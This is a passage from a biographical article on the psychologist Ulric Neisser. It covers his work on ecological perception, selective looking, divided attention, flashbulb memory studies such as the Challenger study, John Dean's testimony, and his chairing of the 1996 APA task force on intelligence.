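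The word "construction" also began to bother him. A psychiatrist who had seen the same process in his patients' hallucinations wrote to congratulate him, but Neisser had not meant that seeing is like hallucinating. He also asked himself what was gained by calling perception constructive "if it always constructed exactly the correct thing".

Cornell had hired Neisser to teach perception, and his two teaching assistants were students of James Gibson. Gibson worked at Cornell with his wife, Eleanor Gibson, a leading researcher on infant perception. Neisser spent hours at their laboratory near the Ithaca airport and played bridge with them. James Gibson told him that the information for perception is in the light and that perception is direct. Neisser first thought this was crazy, then obvious. After a 1970 conference on the subject at Cornell, he came to think it was true and incompatible with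 his 1967 book.

Neisser spent 1973–74 at the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences in California, where he meant to write a second edition of *Cognitive Psychology*. He wrote a chapter or two, found the work too dull to continue and began *Cognition and Reality* instead. He deliberately used the reputation he had earned with the first book to get Gibson's ideas heard.

### Direct perception

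Direct perception is Gibson's view that light reaching the eye carries enough information to specify the surroundings, so perception needs no inner construction. The claim sounds implausible for a single still image, since a small near object and a large far one can cast the same image. Gibson replied that people and the things around them move, and that the resulting changes in the light follow strict rules.

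David Lee, a psychologist who had attended the 1970 conference, worked out a good example. Suppose that a ball of width *s*, at distance *d*, comes straight towards the viewer at speed *v*. The angle it fills at the eye is roughly

θ = *s*/*d*

and this angle grows at the rate *sv*/*d*². Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives *d*/*v*, which is the time left before the ball arrives. The viewer can therefore get the time of arrival from the light alone, without knowing the ball's size, distance or speed.

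Such examples show that the information exists, but not how anyone picks it up. The vision scientist David Marr objected in 1982 that detecting an invariant of this kind is itself an information-processing problem, and a harder one than Gibson realised. Neisser had already raised a similar point in *Perceiving, Anticipating, and Imagining*, a short version of his second book's argument. There he agreed that psychologists must describe the information in the light, but he thought they must also describe whatever in the perceiver accepts and uses it.

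### The perceptual cycle

His answer was the schema, a term he took from Bartlett and from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. For Neisser, a schema is a mental structure that directs what a perceiver looks for. The information the perceiver picks up alters the schema, which then directs further exploration.

Neisser gives the example of an unexpected visitor to his office. He hears a sound and turns towards the door. He already knows where the door is, so he is ready for someone of a certain size at a certain distance. The first look tells him more and guides his next look, perhaps to the visitor's face. Perception does not happen at any single moment in this sequence. Objects in ordinary life also do not appear from nowhere, and a visitor who materialised in the middle of the room would look like a ghost. Neisser therefore objected to the tachistoscope, a device that shows a picture for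 a fraction of a second.

Perception remained constructive in this theory. In 1967 Neisser had held that people construct the object as they experience it, but he now thought they construct a plan for getting more information. The perceiver selects information without altering it, so the next look can correct a wrong expectation. For example, a person who glances up to check the office clock soon finds out if someone has taken it down.

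The theory also gave him a new account of mental images. In the flow charts of the time, imagining a unicorn meant skipping the first few stages of seeing one and running the rest, which made it hard to explain how people tell imagining from seeing. Neisser suggested that an image is a readiness to see something, and that people rarely confuse it with seeing for the same reason that they rarely confuse a plan with carrying it out. He and Nancy Kerr had found that imagining one object hidden inside another helped people remember the pair as much as imagining both in plain view did. This fits his account, because a person can expect to find a hidden object even though it could not appear in a mental picture.

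Neisser's cycle does not easily explain what people perceive in a single glance. In 1996 Simon Thorpe and colleagues showed people unfamiliar photographs for a fiftieth of a second, too briefly for them to explore the picture, and they judged correctly 94 per cent of the time whether each contained an animal. Neisser could answer that the viewers knew to expect animals, but then the schema would have to act mostly within one look, and he did not explain how.

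### What he would not give up

The Gibsons advised Neisser to avoid schemata. Mace, a follower of James Gibson, summarises Gibson's doctrine as direct perception, with no intervening images, representations or schemata. Gibson extended this to memory, which he regarded as perception stretched over time, and Neisser told Szokolszky that this "didn't make a nickel's worth of sense to me". Neisser could close his eyes and picture Gibson at the end of the table, and nothing in the light corresponded to that. He concluded that remembering, planning and imagining need mental representations even if perceiving does not.

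He put this more firmly in 1997 than he had in the 1970s. In *Perceiving, Anticipating, and Imagining*, he dismissed "percepts" as ghostly and doubted whether a schema represents anything. Readers who thought he had abandoned representation had some grounds, although it is hard to describe a structure that stores where the office clock hangs as anything but a representation.

### The case against the laboratory

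*Cognition and Reality* made "ecological validity" a common phrase among cognitive psychologists. It means the degree to which a study's tasks and settings resemble those in which people ordinarily perceive, think and remember. The Brains Blog's *Remembering Ulric Neisser* (2012) quotes the four demands Neisser made of his colleagues:

1. Study cognition in ordinary surroundings and purposeful activity, choosing variables because they matter there and not because they are easy to control.
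2. Describe the environment in detail, and spend less effort on hypothetical models of the mind.
3. Take account of the complex skills that people develop, which brief and meaningless tasks given to beginners cannot reveal.
4. Consider what the results imply about human nature.

He said explicitly that he did not want to end laboratory experiments.

Many reviewers disliked the book. Neisser told Szokolszky that colleagues had long thought Gibson eccentric and now decided that Neisser was too. He claimed to prefer a bad review from David Rumelhart, a leading modeller of cognition, to the good one a behaviorist had given his first book. But James Cutting, who joined Cornell in 1980, writes in the Association for Psychological Science memoirs that the book's reception still hurt Neisser.

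### Selective looking

Neisser got the idea for his best-known experiments at a window at twilight, when he noticed he could look either at the scene outside or at the reflection of the room. In *Selective looking*, Neisser and Becklen (1975) reproduced this by superimposing two video episodes on one screen. One showed a hand-slapping game and the other men passing a ball. Viewers pressed a key at each important event in one episode and ignored the other.

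They did this easily even though the two episodes filled the same space, but they found it very hard to follow both at once. They rarely noticed odd events in the episode they were ignoring, as when the hand-game players stopped to shake hands. Showing one episode to each eye did not help. If attention worked by blocking an input channel, as in Broadbent's theory, separate eyes should have made the task easier. Neisser argued that there was no filter. In his view, the viewers picked up one episode because they were anticipating it from moment to moment, and they did nothing with the other.

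In a version he published in 1979, viewers counted passes by one of two superimposed basketball teams while a woman with an open umbrella strolled across the screen. Only 6 of 28 noticed her. Becklen later repeated the test with 85 viewers, and 18 noticed her, again 21 per cent. People who watched without counting saw her easily.

The superimposed figures are transparent, so viewers might have missed the umbrella woman because she was hard to see, not because their attention was elsewhere. In 1999 Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris tested this by comparing superimposed films with ordinary ones, in which the players and the intruder (either the umbrella woman or a person in a gorilla suit) appeared solid. In the superimposed films, 42 per cent of viewers noticed the intruder, compared with 67 per cent in the ordinary films. Transparency made the intruder harder to see, but a third of viewers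 still missed a solid one.

Viewers might also have seen the intruder and forgotten her before anyone asked. Emily Ward and Brian Scholl told observers to report anything unexpected at once, but the observers still missed it. Ward and Scholl concluded that the failure lies in seeing, not in memory, according to the Psychonomic Society's *Wide awake and seeing nothing*. Neisser's theory fits this result better than a theory in which people perceive everything and then discard most of it. However, his theory does not explain why a fifth of his viewers noticed the woman.

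### Reading while taking dictation

Neisser thought that psychologists underestimated attention because they tested beginners. Spelke, Hirst and Neisser (1976), in *Skills of divided attention*, trained two people, Diane and John, for an hour a day, five days a week, over about seventeen weeks. They read short stories silently while writing down unrelated words that an experimenter dictated, at about ten words a minute. Their reading slowed sharply at first and recovered in about six weeks. The experimenters then compared reading with and without dictation over six sessions:

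| | Words per minute, with dictation | Words per minute, reading only | Questions right, with dictation | Questions right, reading only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diane | 331 | 329 | 99% | 99% |
| John | 477 | 491 | 86% | 96% |

John's ten-point drop in comprehension during dictation disappeared in a stricter test some weeks later, when he recalled 90 per cent of the ideas in a passage with dictation and 88 per cent without.

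At this stage Diane and John seemed to be writing automatically. The experimenters slipped in runs of twenty related words, such as "trolley, skates, truck, horse", and neither reader noticed, although both noticed rhymes at once. When asked to watch for such runs, John spotted a category after about three words and Diane after five. Their reading slowed again and then recovered. Finally they learned to write each word's category instead of the word itself, which required understanding the word, while still reading at normal speed. Spelke and colleagues concluded that attention has no fixed capacity.

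At ten words a minute, the readers had six seconds for each word, so they may simply have switched quickly between the tasks. In *Dividing attention without alternation or automaticity*, Hirst, Spelke and colleagues (1980) trained more people to test this. Some practised on easy stories, where a reader can skip ahead and find spare moments, and then moved to denser encyclopedia articles. Most kept up their speed, which suggests that they had not been relying on spare moments. Others learned to copy whole sentences and showed signs of understanding them. Critics still doubted that practice could enable people to divide attention between two complex language tasks. In *Limited capacity theories and the notion of automaticity* (1981), Neisser, Hirst and Spelke answered that a central mechanism of limited capacity might not exist and that psychologists could not take it for granted. The experiments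 show that practice greatly raises the limit, and they support this cautious conclusion. They tested too few people, with dictation too slow, to support the stronger claim that there is no limit.

### A prediction that failed

When Neisser returned to Cornell in 1996, Simons and Daniel Levin were studying change blindness, the failure to notice large changes to a scene. In one of their films, a different actor replaced the first between shots, and about two-thirds of 40 viewers missed the change. Simons recalls in the Association for Psychological Science memoirs that Neisser objected to the method. He argued that watching a film is passive and indirect, and that people would miss fewer changes in real life.

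Simons and Levin tested this on the Cornell campus. An experimenter stopped a pedestrian to ask for directions, and two men carrying a door walked between them. Behind the door, a second experimenter took the first one's place and carried on the conversation. Of 15 pedestrians, 8 did not notice that they were talking to someone else. Those who did notice were all about the experimenters' age, so Simons and Levin repeated the test dressed as construction workers and approached only students. This time 8 of 12 missed the change.

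The samples are too small to compare the rates on film and in life precisely, but they clearly rule out the idea that a live encounter protects people from such errors. The result counts more against Neisser's view of the laboratory than against the perceptual cycle, because someone giving directions needs to know that a lost stranger is listening, and either man fits that schema. Neisser accepted the refutation without taking it personally, and Simons counts the refutation among his proudest achievements.

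### Which book psychologists followed

One reader of the memoirs, who had met Neisser in 1981, asks in a comment whether the Gibsons led him into a blind alley. The reader points out that current experimental journals are full of work in the style of the 1967 book, with little trace of the later one. Ten years after *Cognition and Reality*, Palmer and Kimchi (1986) described information processing as the dominant approach. Its main assumption, that the mind works on internal representations, is still standard.

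The objection is right about theory, since few psychologists today would explain an experiment by the perceptual cycle and most take representations for granted. It is less fair to the experiments, because selective looking grew into a large field of research, though mostly among people who do not share Neisser's view of perception. Mind Hacks adds that psychologists rediscovered many of his criticisms in the 1990s and 2000s, when some of them began to study how thinking depends on the body and its surroundings. Neisser had modest expectations. In 1997, while writing the article on ecological psychology for an encyclopedia of cognitive science, he remarked that it came to eleven pages out of a thousand.

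## Memory, the self and intelligence, 1978–2012

After *Cognition and Reality*, Neisser wondered whether he could do for memory what James Gibson had done for perception. In about 1977 he began teaching a small Cornell course on memory in natural circumstances. He told Szokolszky that he had trouble filling the syllabus and thought nobody else was interested. Then he heard about a conference on practical aspects of memory, planned for 1978 in Cardiff, and submitted a short paper. The organisers asked him to give the opening address.

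In the address, "Memory: What Are the Important Questions?", he said that if X is an interesting or socially significant aspect of memory, then "psychologists have hardly ever studied X". They could not tell a curious friend why people remember so little of early childhood, why they forget appointments, or how they find their way around a home town after thirty years away. The laws they had established, such as that practice helps, were already obvious to kindergartners. He also doubted that forgetting was a single thing with a single explanation, any more than crime is.

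He was exaggerating, as his own anthology showed. *Memory Observed* (1982) reprinted the address alongside earlier studies of the kind he had asked for. In one, from 1899, F. W. Colegrove had asked people where they were when they heard of Lincoln's assassination. In another, Marigold Linton had spent six years testing her memory for events in her own life. But most memory researchers had paid little attention to such work.

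### John Dean and the tapes

Psychologists can rarely check people's memories of their lives against a record, but the Watergate scandal gave Neisser a chance to. In June 1973 John Dean, a former counsel to President Nixon, described dozens of White House meetings to a Senate committee in such detail that some writers called him "the human tape recorder". The committee then learned that Nixon had been secretly taping conversations in the Oval Office. In *John Dean's Memory*, Neisser (1981) compared Dean's testimony with the published transcripts of two meetings.

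Dean met Nixon on 15 September 1972, just after a grand jury had indicted seven men for the Watergate burglary but nobody senior. Dean testified that Nixon asked him to sit down, told him he had done a good job and was pleased that the case had stopped with Gordon Liddy, one of the seven. Dean also recalled warning that the cover-up might unravel. The opening of the transcript contains none of this, and later in the meeting Dean predicted that nothing would "come crashing down". Nixon later praised him for "putting your fingers in the leaks", but Dean did not recall the phrase. Neisser concluded that Dean had remembered the meeting as he wished it had gone.

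Dean remembered the meeting of 21 March 1973, when he told Nixon that there was a "cancer" close to the presidency, much better. He gave the gist of the first hour accurately, but he had prepared that hour as a report and did most of the talking. He left out almost everything after Robert Haldeman, Nixon's chief of staff, joined them. In both parts of the meeting, Nixon said repeatedly that he could find a million dollars for the burglars, who were demanding money. Dean remembered the remark but placed it in a meeting eight days earlier.

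Psychologists usually distinguished episodic memory, for particular events, from semantic memory, for general knowledge. Neisser thought Dean's recollections were neither, and called them "repisodic". Dean believed he was recalling single conversations, but each scene stood for something that had happened many times. Dean was right that there was a cover-up and that Nixon knew of it, although his account of the opening of the 15 September meeting would have scored near zero on a standard count of matching ideas.

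Neisser warned that one case could not show how everyone remembers, and guessed that Dean, an ambitious man giving historic testimony, reconstructed more than most people do. Repisodic memory is also a limited guide to testimony, because a witness with a false general belief could produce equally vivid scenes, and only outside evidence would show the difference. Derek Edwards and Jonathan Potter objected in 1992 that Dean was defending himself under cross-examination, so his words were partly an argument and not just a report of what he remembered. Neisser had already admitted that he could not tell whether Dean had changed some of the wording on purpose.

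### Where people were when they heard

Neisser was also suspicious of flashbulb memories, which are vivid memories of the circumstances in which one learned of a striking event. Roger Brown and James Kulik introduced the term in 1977 after asking people how they had heard of President Kennedy's assassination in 1963. They suggested that a special brain mechanism preserves the scene when news is surprising and important. But they had no record from the time of how these people had heard the news, so they could not tell whether the memories were accurate.

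For years Neisser remembered hearing about the attack on Pearl Harbor while listening to a baseball game on the radio, until he realised that nobody broadcasts baseball in December. He may have got only the sport wrong. Charles Thompson and Thaddeus Cowan pointed out in 1986 that a football game was on the air that afternoon between the New York Giants and the Brooklyn Dodgers, teams that shared their names with baseball clubs.

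The space shuttle Challenger exploded on 28 January 1986, and the next morning 106 students in an Emory psychology class answered questions about how they had heard the news. In the autumn of 1988, about 32 months later, the 44 who were still at Emory answered the same questions again. *Phantom flashbulbs* (Neisser and Harsch, 1992) begins with one of them, "RT". In 1988 she recalled seeing a news flash on television in her dormitory room with her roommate, and she gave the highest confidence rating to her memory of where she was, what she was doing, who was with her and how she heard. But the day after the explosion, she had written that some people walked into her religion class talking about it.

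Nicole Harsch returned to the data for her dissertation. In *Flashbulb Memories as Narrative Tales*, Harsch (2010) explains that coders compared the two accounts on place, activity and informant, giving 0 to 2 points for each. They added one more point if the time of day and the other people present mostly matched, for a maximum of 7. RT's answers earn 0. The average score was 2.95. Only three students scored 7 and four scored 6, while fifteen scored 0 or 1. But average confidence was 4.17 out of 5, and only eleven students remembered filling in the first questionnaire.

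Harsch interviewed 40 of them the following spring. She asked them to picture the surroundings, recall events backwards and imagine another person's view, but none of this helped them recall their original accounts. Finally she showed them those accounts in their own handwriting. Many were astonished, and nobody who had been wrong claimed to remember the original version. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was only 0.29, which could be due to chance, but the group was too small to rule out a weak link.

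Neisser and Harsch suspected that many students were remembering a real moment, but a later one. The share who said they had first heard from television rose from 21 to 45 per cent, and RT really had gone to her room after class and watched the coverage. Harsch later tested whether the memories had changed into better stories and found that they had not. Coders judged the last versions less interesting, although the comparison is uncertain because these were spoken and the earlier ones written. Many students still preferred the new version because it fitted their lives better. One man who had named the wrong dorm-mate as his informant explained that he rarely had much contact with the right one.

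### Living through an earthquake

In October 1989 an earthquake struck the San Francisco area during the World Series. Eugene Winograd, a colleague at Emory, recalls in the Association for Psychological Science memoirs that Neisser was waiting for him the next morning, and that they had questionnaires ready within a day. They recruited students in Atlanta, who had only heard the news, and colleagues at Berkeley and Santa Cruz helped them recruit people who had felt the earthquake. Neisser, Winograd and their co-authors questioned both groups again in spring 1991 and published the results in 1996.

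The Californians remembered their own experience almost perfectly, while the Atlantans were much less accurate about how they had heard the news. Strong emotion does not explain this difference well, because people who reported more of it did not remember reliably better. Neisser's group thought that telling the story repeatedly might have helped. Living through the earthquake also made the Challenger students' mistake less likely, because a person may hear the same news from a friend, a radio and a television but feels the main shock only once. One weakness of the comparison is that the two groups were remembering different kinds of event.

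Later studies have mostly confirmed that flashbulb memories are less accurate than they feel. On 12 September 2001, Jennifer Talarico and David Rubin had students at Duke University record how they had heard of the previous day's attacks, along with an ordinary recent event. Over the following months the two memories lost consistency at about the same rate, but the students continued to believe more strongly in the flashbulb memory. William Hirst, who had worked with Neisser on reading and dictation, led a survey that followed Americans for ten years. They forgot quickly in the first year and little after that, while their confidence stayed high.

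But the Challenger students may have been unusually inaccurate. Lia Kvavilashvili and colleagues tested 124 British adults two and three years after the 2001 attacks and found major distortions in only 9 and 7 per cent of the memories. Those distortions fitted Neisser and Harsch's idea that people recall a later moment. Curci and Conway (2012) add that Brown and Kulik had allowed for some errors and reconstruction from the start. Neisser's results are strong evidence against the idea of a mental photograph, but weaker evidence against the milder claim that people remember such moments unusually well.

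### The everyday memory dispute

Banaji and Crowder's *The Bankruptcy of Everyday Memory* (1989) was the best-known attack on the research Neisser had called for at Cardiff. They imagined an "everyday chemistry movement" that studied rising dough and rusting armour instead of using test tubes. They argued that realistic methods did not make conclusions general, because everyday situations differ in too many uncontrolled ways. One of their examples was a study in which a researcher tested his wife's memory for the frequency of events on a 47-day bicycle tour and found that she did better than people who had not been on the trip.

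They preferred artificial methods that led to general principles. Thomas Landauer and Robert Bjork, for example, had people memorise invented names and found that rehearsing them at steadily longer intervals helped, a technique anyone can use. But laboratory control did not guarantee a general result here either. Jeffrey Karpicke and Henry Roediger reported in 2007 that increasing intervals worked better than equal ones on a test soon afterwards, but worse after two days.

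Neisser replied in 1991 by listing discoveries that he believed no traditional laboratory study could have made, according to Hyman in *Creating False Autobiographical Memories*. One was that flashbulb memories are often entirely wrong. This is a good reply to the charge that the movement had found nothing, since experimenters cannot stage a national disaster. Banaji and Crowder could respond, as they had already argued, that flashbulb memories seemed to follow ordinary principles of memory. The Challenger study also depended on laboratory practices, including a dated baseline and independent coders.

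Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) traced the quarrel to two ideas of what memory is. Researchers who think of memory as a storehouse should count how much of its contents remains, while those who think of it as a description of the past should ask how accurate the description is. Someone who recalls ten of twenty facts and invents none scores lower on quantity but higher on accuracy than someone who recalls twelve and invents six. Neisser's studies of Dean and the Challenger students were mainly about accuracy, which researchers can also measure in a laboratory.

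Neisser told Hyman that his claim had been right when he made it and that the field had needed the push. In 1997 he told Szokolszky that many people now studied memory in natural conditions, but that neither he nor anyone else had an ecological theory of it.

He also served on the advisory board of the False Memory Syndrome Foundation. Parents whose adult children had accused them of sexual abuse helped to found it in 1992. The foundation argued that some therapists were leading patients to "recover" memories of abuse that had never happened. Critics objected that the syndrome was not a recognised diagnosis and that the foundation helped to discredit real victims.

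### Emory and five kinds of self-knowledge

At Emory, Neisser held a Woodruff professorship and founded the Emory Cognition Project. Faculty and graduate students spent a semester debating a topic such as concepts, memory or the self, then held a conference with outside speakers. Most of the conferences led to books.

In "Five Kinds of Self-Knowledge" (1988), he argued that people know themselves through several sources of information:

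- The **ecological self** is the person as an agent in the immediate surroundings, which people perceive directly.
- The **interpersonal self** appears in exchanges with others, as when a baby and a parent trade smiles.
- The **extended self** has a remembered past and an expected future.
- The **private self** has experiences, such as dreams and pains, that nobody else shares.
- The **conceptual self** consists of people's beliefs about themselves, including their roles and traits.

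He took the first from Gibson, who held that all perception is also self-perception. David Lee and Eric Aronson had shown how this works in 1974, when they stood toddlers in a small room with movable walls. When the walls slid, many of the children swayed or fell, because the light reaching their eyes changed much as it would if they were tipping over.

Evidence for the interpersonal self in very young babies was less secure. Lynne Murray and Colwyn Trevarthen had reported that two-month-olds became upset when a live video of their mother switched to a replay, in which she no longer responded to their smiles. Philippe Rochat, Neisser and Viorica Marian repeated the experiment in 1998 and did not find the effect, but another group later found it using a smoother switch from live video to replay.

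### Two ways of seeing

By the 1990s Neisser had found a way to keep both Gibson's theory and part of his own earlier one. In the 1980s he had learned of experiments on monkeys in Mortimer Mishkin's laboratory. Monkeys with damage to a lower route through the visual brain could no longer tell which object was correct, while those with damage to an upper route knew the correct object but reached in the wrong direction. Researchers called the two routes the "what" and "where" systems.

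Neisser thought Gibson was right about the "where" system, which guides movement by direct perception and, in his view, needs no mental representations. He also thought Gibson was wrong about the "what" system, which identifies things, often wrongly, and does need representations. He compared this second system to a neural network, the kind of model Hinton had taught at the 1988 workshop. In a 1994 paper, Neisser added a third system, for responding to other people.

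The division gained some support in 1991, when Melvyn Goodale, David Milner and colleagues described a brain-damaged woman who could not report the angle of a slot but could post a card through it. Later work has made the boundary less clear. Some early experiments suggested that size illusions affect what people see but not how they grasp, yet in 2016 Karl Kopiske and colleagues found in several laboratories that such an illusion affected grasping too. Neural networks don't belong only on the "what" side either, since engineers also use them to judge distance and control robots. Neisser's contrast between action and identification is still useful, but his claim that one system works without representations is much harder to defend.

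### Academic and general intelligence

Neisser had questioned intelligence tests on similar grounds since 1976, when he published a chapter called "General, Academic, and Artificial Intelligence". School and test problems are set by other people, supply all the necessary information, and have little intrinsic interest or connection with ordinary life. He called skill at solving such problems academic intelligence. General intelligence meant acting sensibly in view of one's own goals and the facts as one discovers them. By this standard, a program that proved theorems from premises its programmer had typed in was solving an academic problem.

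In 1979 he added that "intelligent" has no strict definition. People apply the word to anyone who sufficiently resembles an ideal intelligent person, whether in quick reasoning, wide knowledge or good judgment, so no single test can capture intelligence.

In 1985, Terezinha Carraher and colleagues reported that Brazilian children who sold goods in street markets got 98 per cent of sums right when researchers posed as customers, but only 37 per cent when given the same kind of sums as bare arithmetic. This shows that a test can badly underestimate a skill, but not that a separate general ability exists. Linda Gottfredson argued in 2003 that evidence for a distinct "practical intelligence" was thin.

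### "Intelligence: Knowns and Unknowns"

In 1994 Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray argued in *The Bell Curve* that intelligence largely determines success in America, and that genes might partly explain differences in average scores between racial groups. The American Psychological Association asked Neisser to chair a task force of eleven researchers with differing views, and they published a joint report in February 1996.

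The task force agreed that intelligence tests predict some things fairly well. Scores correlated at about 0.5 with school grades, so they accounted for about a quarter of the variation in grades (0.5 squared is 0.25). Heritability, the share of the variation within a population that is associated with genetic differences, was about 0.45 in childhood and 0.75 by late adolescence. Schooling also raised scores. The task force noted that standard tests do not measure creativity, wisdom, practical sense or social sensitivity.

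Black Americans scored on average about 15 points below White Americans, though the gap might be shrinking. The task force did not think that obvious bias in the tests or differences in income could fully explain the gap. Cultural explanations were plausible but had little direct support, and there was "certainly no such support for a genetic interpretation". High heritability within each group does not show that the difference between the groups is genetic. If a farmer sows the same mixed seed in a rich field and a poor one, genes may explain most differences in height within each field, while the soil explains the whole average difference between the fields. The task force concluded that "no one knows what causes this differential".

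### Rising scores

The task force was also puzzled by the Flynn effect, the steady rise in test scores that the political scientist James Flynn had documented in many countries. Neisser organised a conference on it at Emory in 1996 and edited the resulting book, *The Rising Curve* (1998). American scores had risen by about 3 points a decade. At that rate, children who averaged 100 in 1932 would average about 80 on the norms of 1997, and a quarter of them would fall below 70, a usual cutoff for intellectual disability. Neisser did not believe that their generation had been so limited, and concluded that the tests measure something narrower than intelligence. He suspected that constant exposure to pictures and screens had trained people in the visual puzzles on which scores had risen most.

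Other contributors favoured better nutrition or schooling, and the book did not settle the question. But the rise showed that environmental changes could move a population's average IQ by 15 points in fifty years, as much as the gap between Black and White Americans. This removes the argument that the gap is too large for the environment to explain, though it does not prove what caused the gap.

Later research has answered several of the report's open questions. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined studies of more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education adds 1 to 5 IQ points. Scores have also stopped rising in some countries. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg found that Norwegian men's scores fell among those born after the mid-1970s, and that both the earlier rise and the later fall appeared between brothers. Immigration and differences in family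 size therefore cannot be the main cause.

In a 2012 update to the report, Richard Nisbett and colleagues judged that the test-score gap between Black and White Americans had narrowed and that the evidence pointed to environmental causes. A minority of researchers dispute both conclusions. Genetic studies have since found many variants linked to test scores, each with a tiny effect. In 2018 Jeanne Savage and colleagues could predict only about 5 per cent of the variation in scores from these variants, far less than many people had expected from the heritability figures.

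### Honors

In October 1980 Neisser gave Ohio State University's first Delos D. Wickens Lecture, in which he presented the Dean study. He was a member of the National Academy of Sciences and held Guggenheim and Sloan fellowships. In 1999 Winograd, Robyn Fivush and Hirst edited a volume of essays in his honor, *Ecological Approaches to Cognition*. A 2002 ranking of the most eminent psychologists of the twentieth century placed him 32nd. He died in Ithaca on 17 February 2012.
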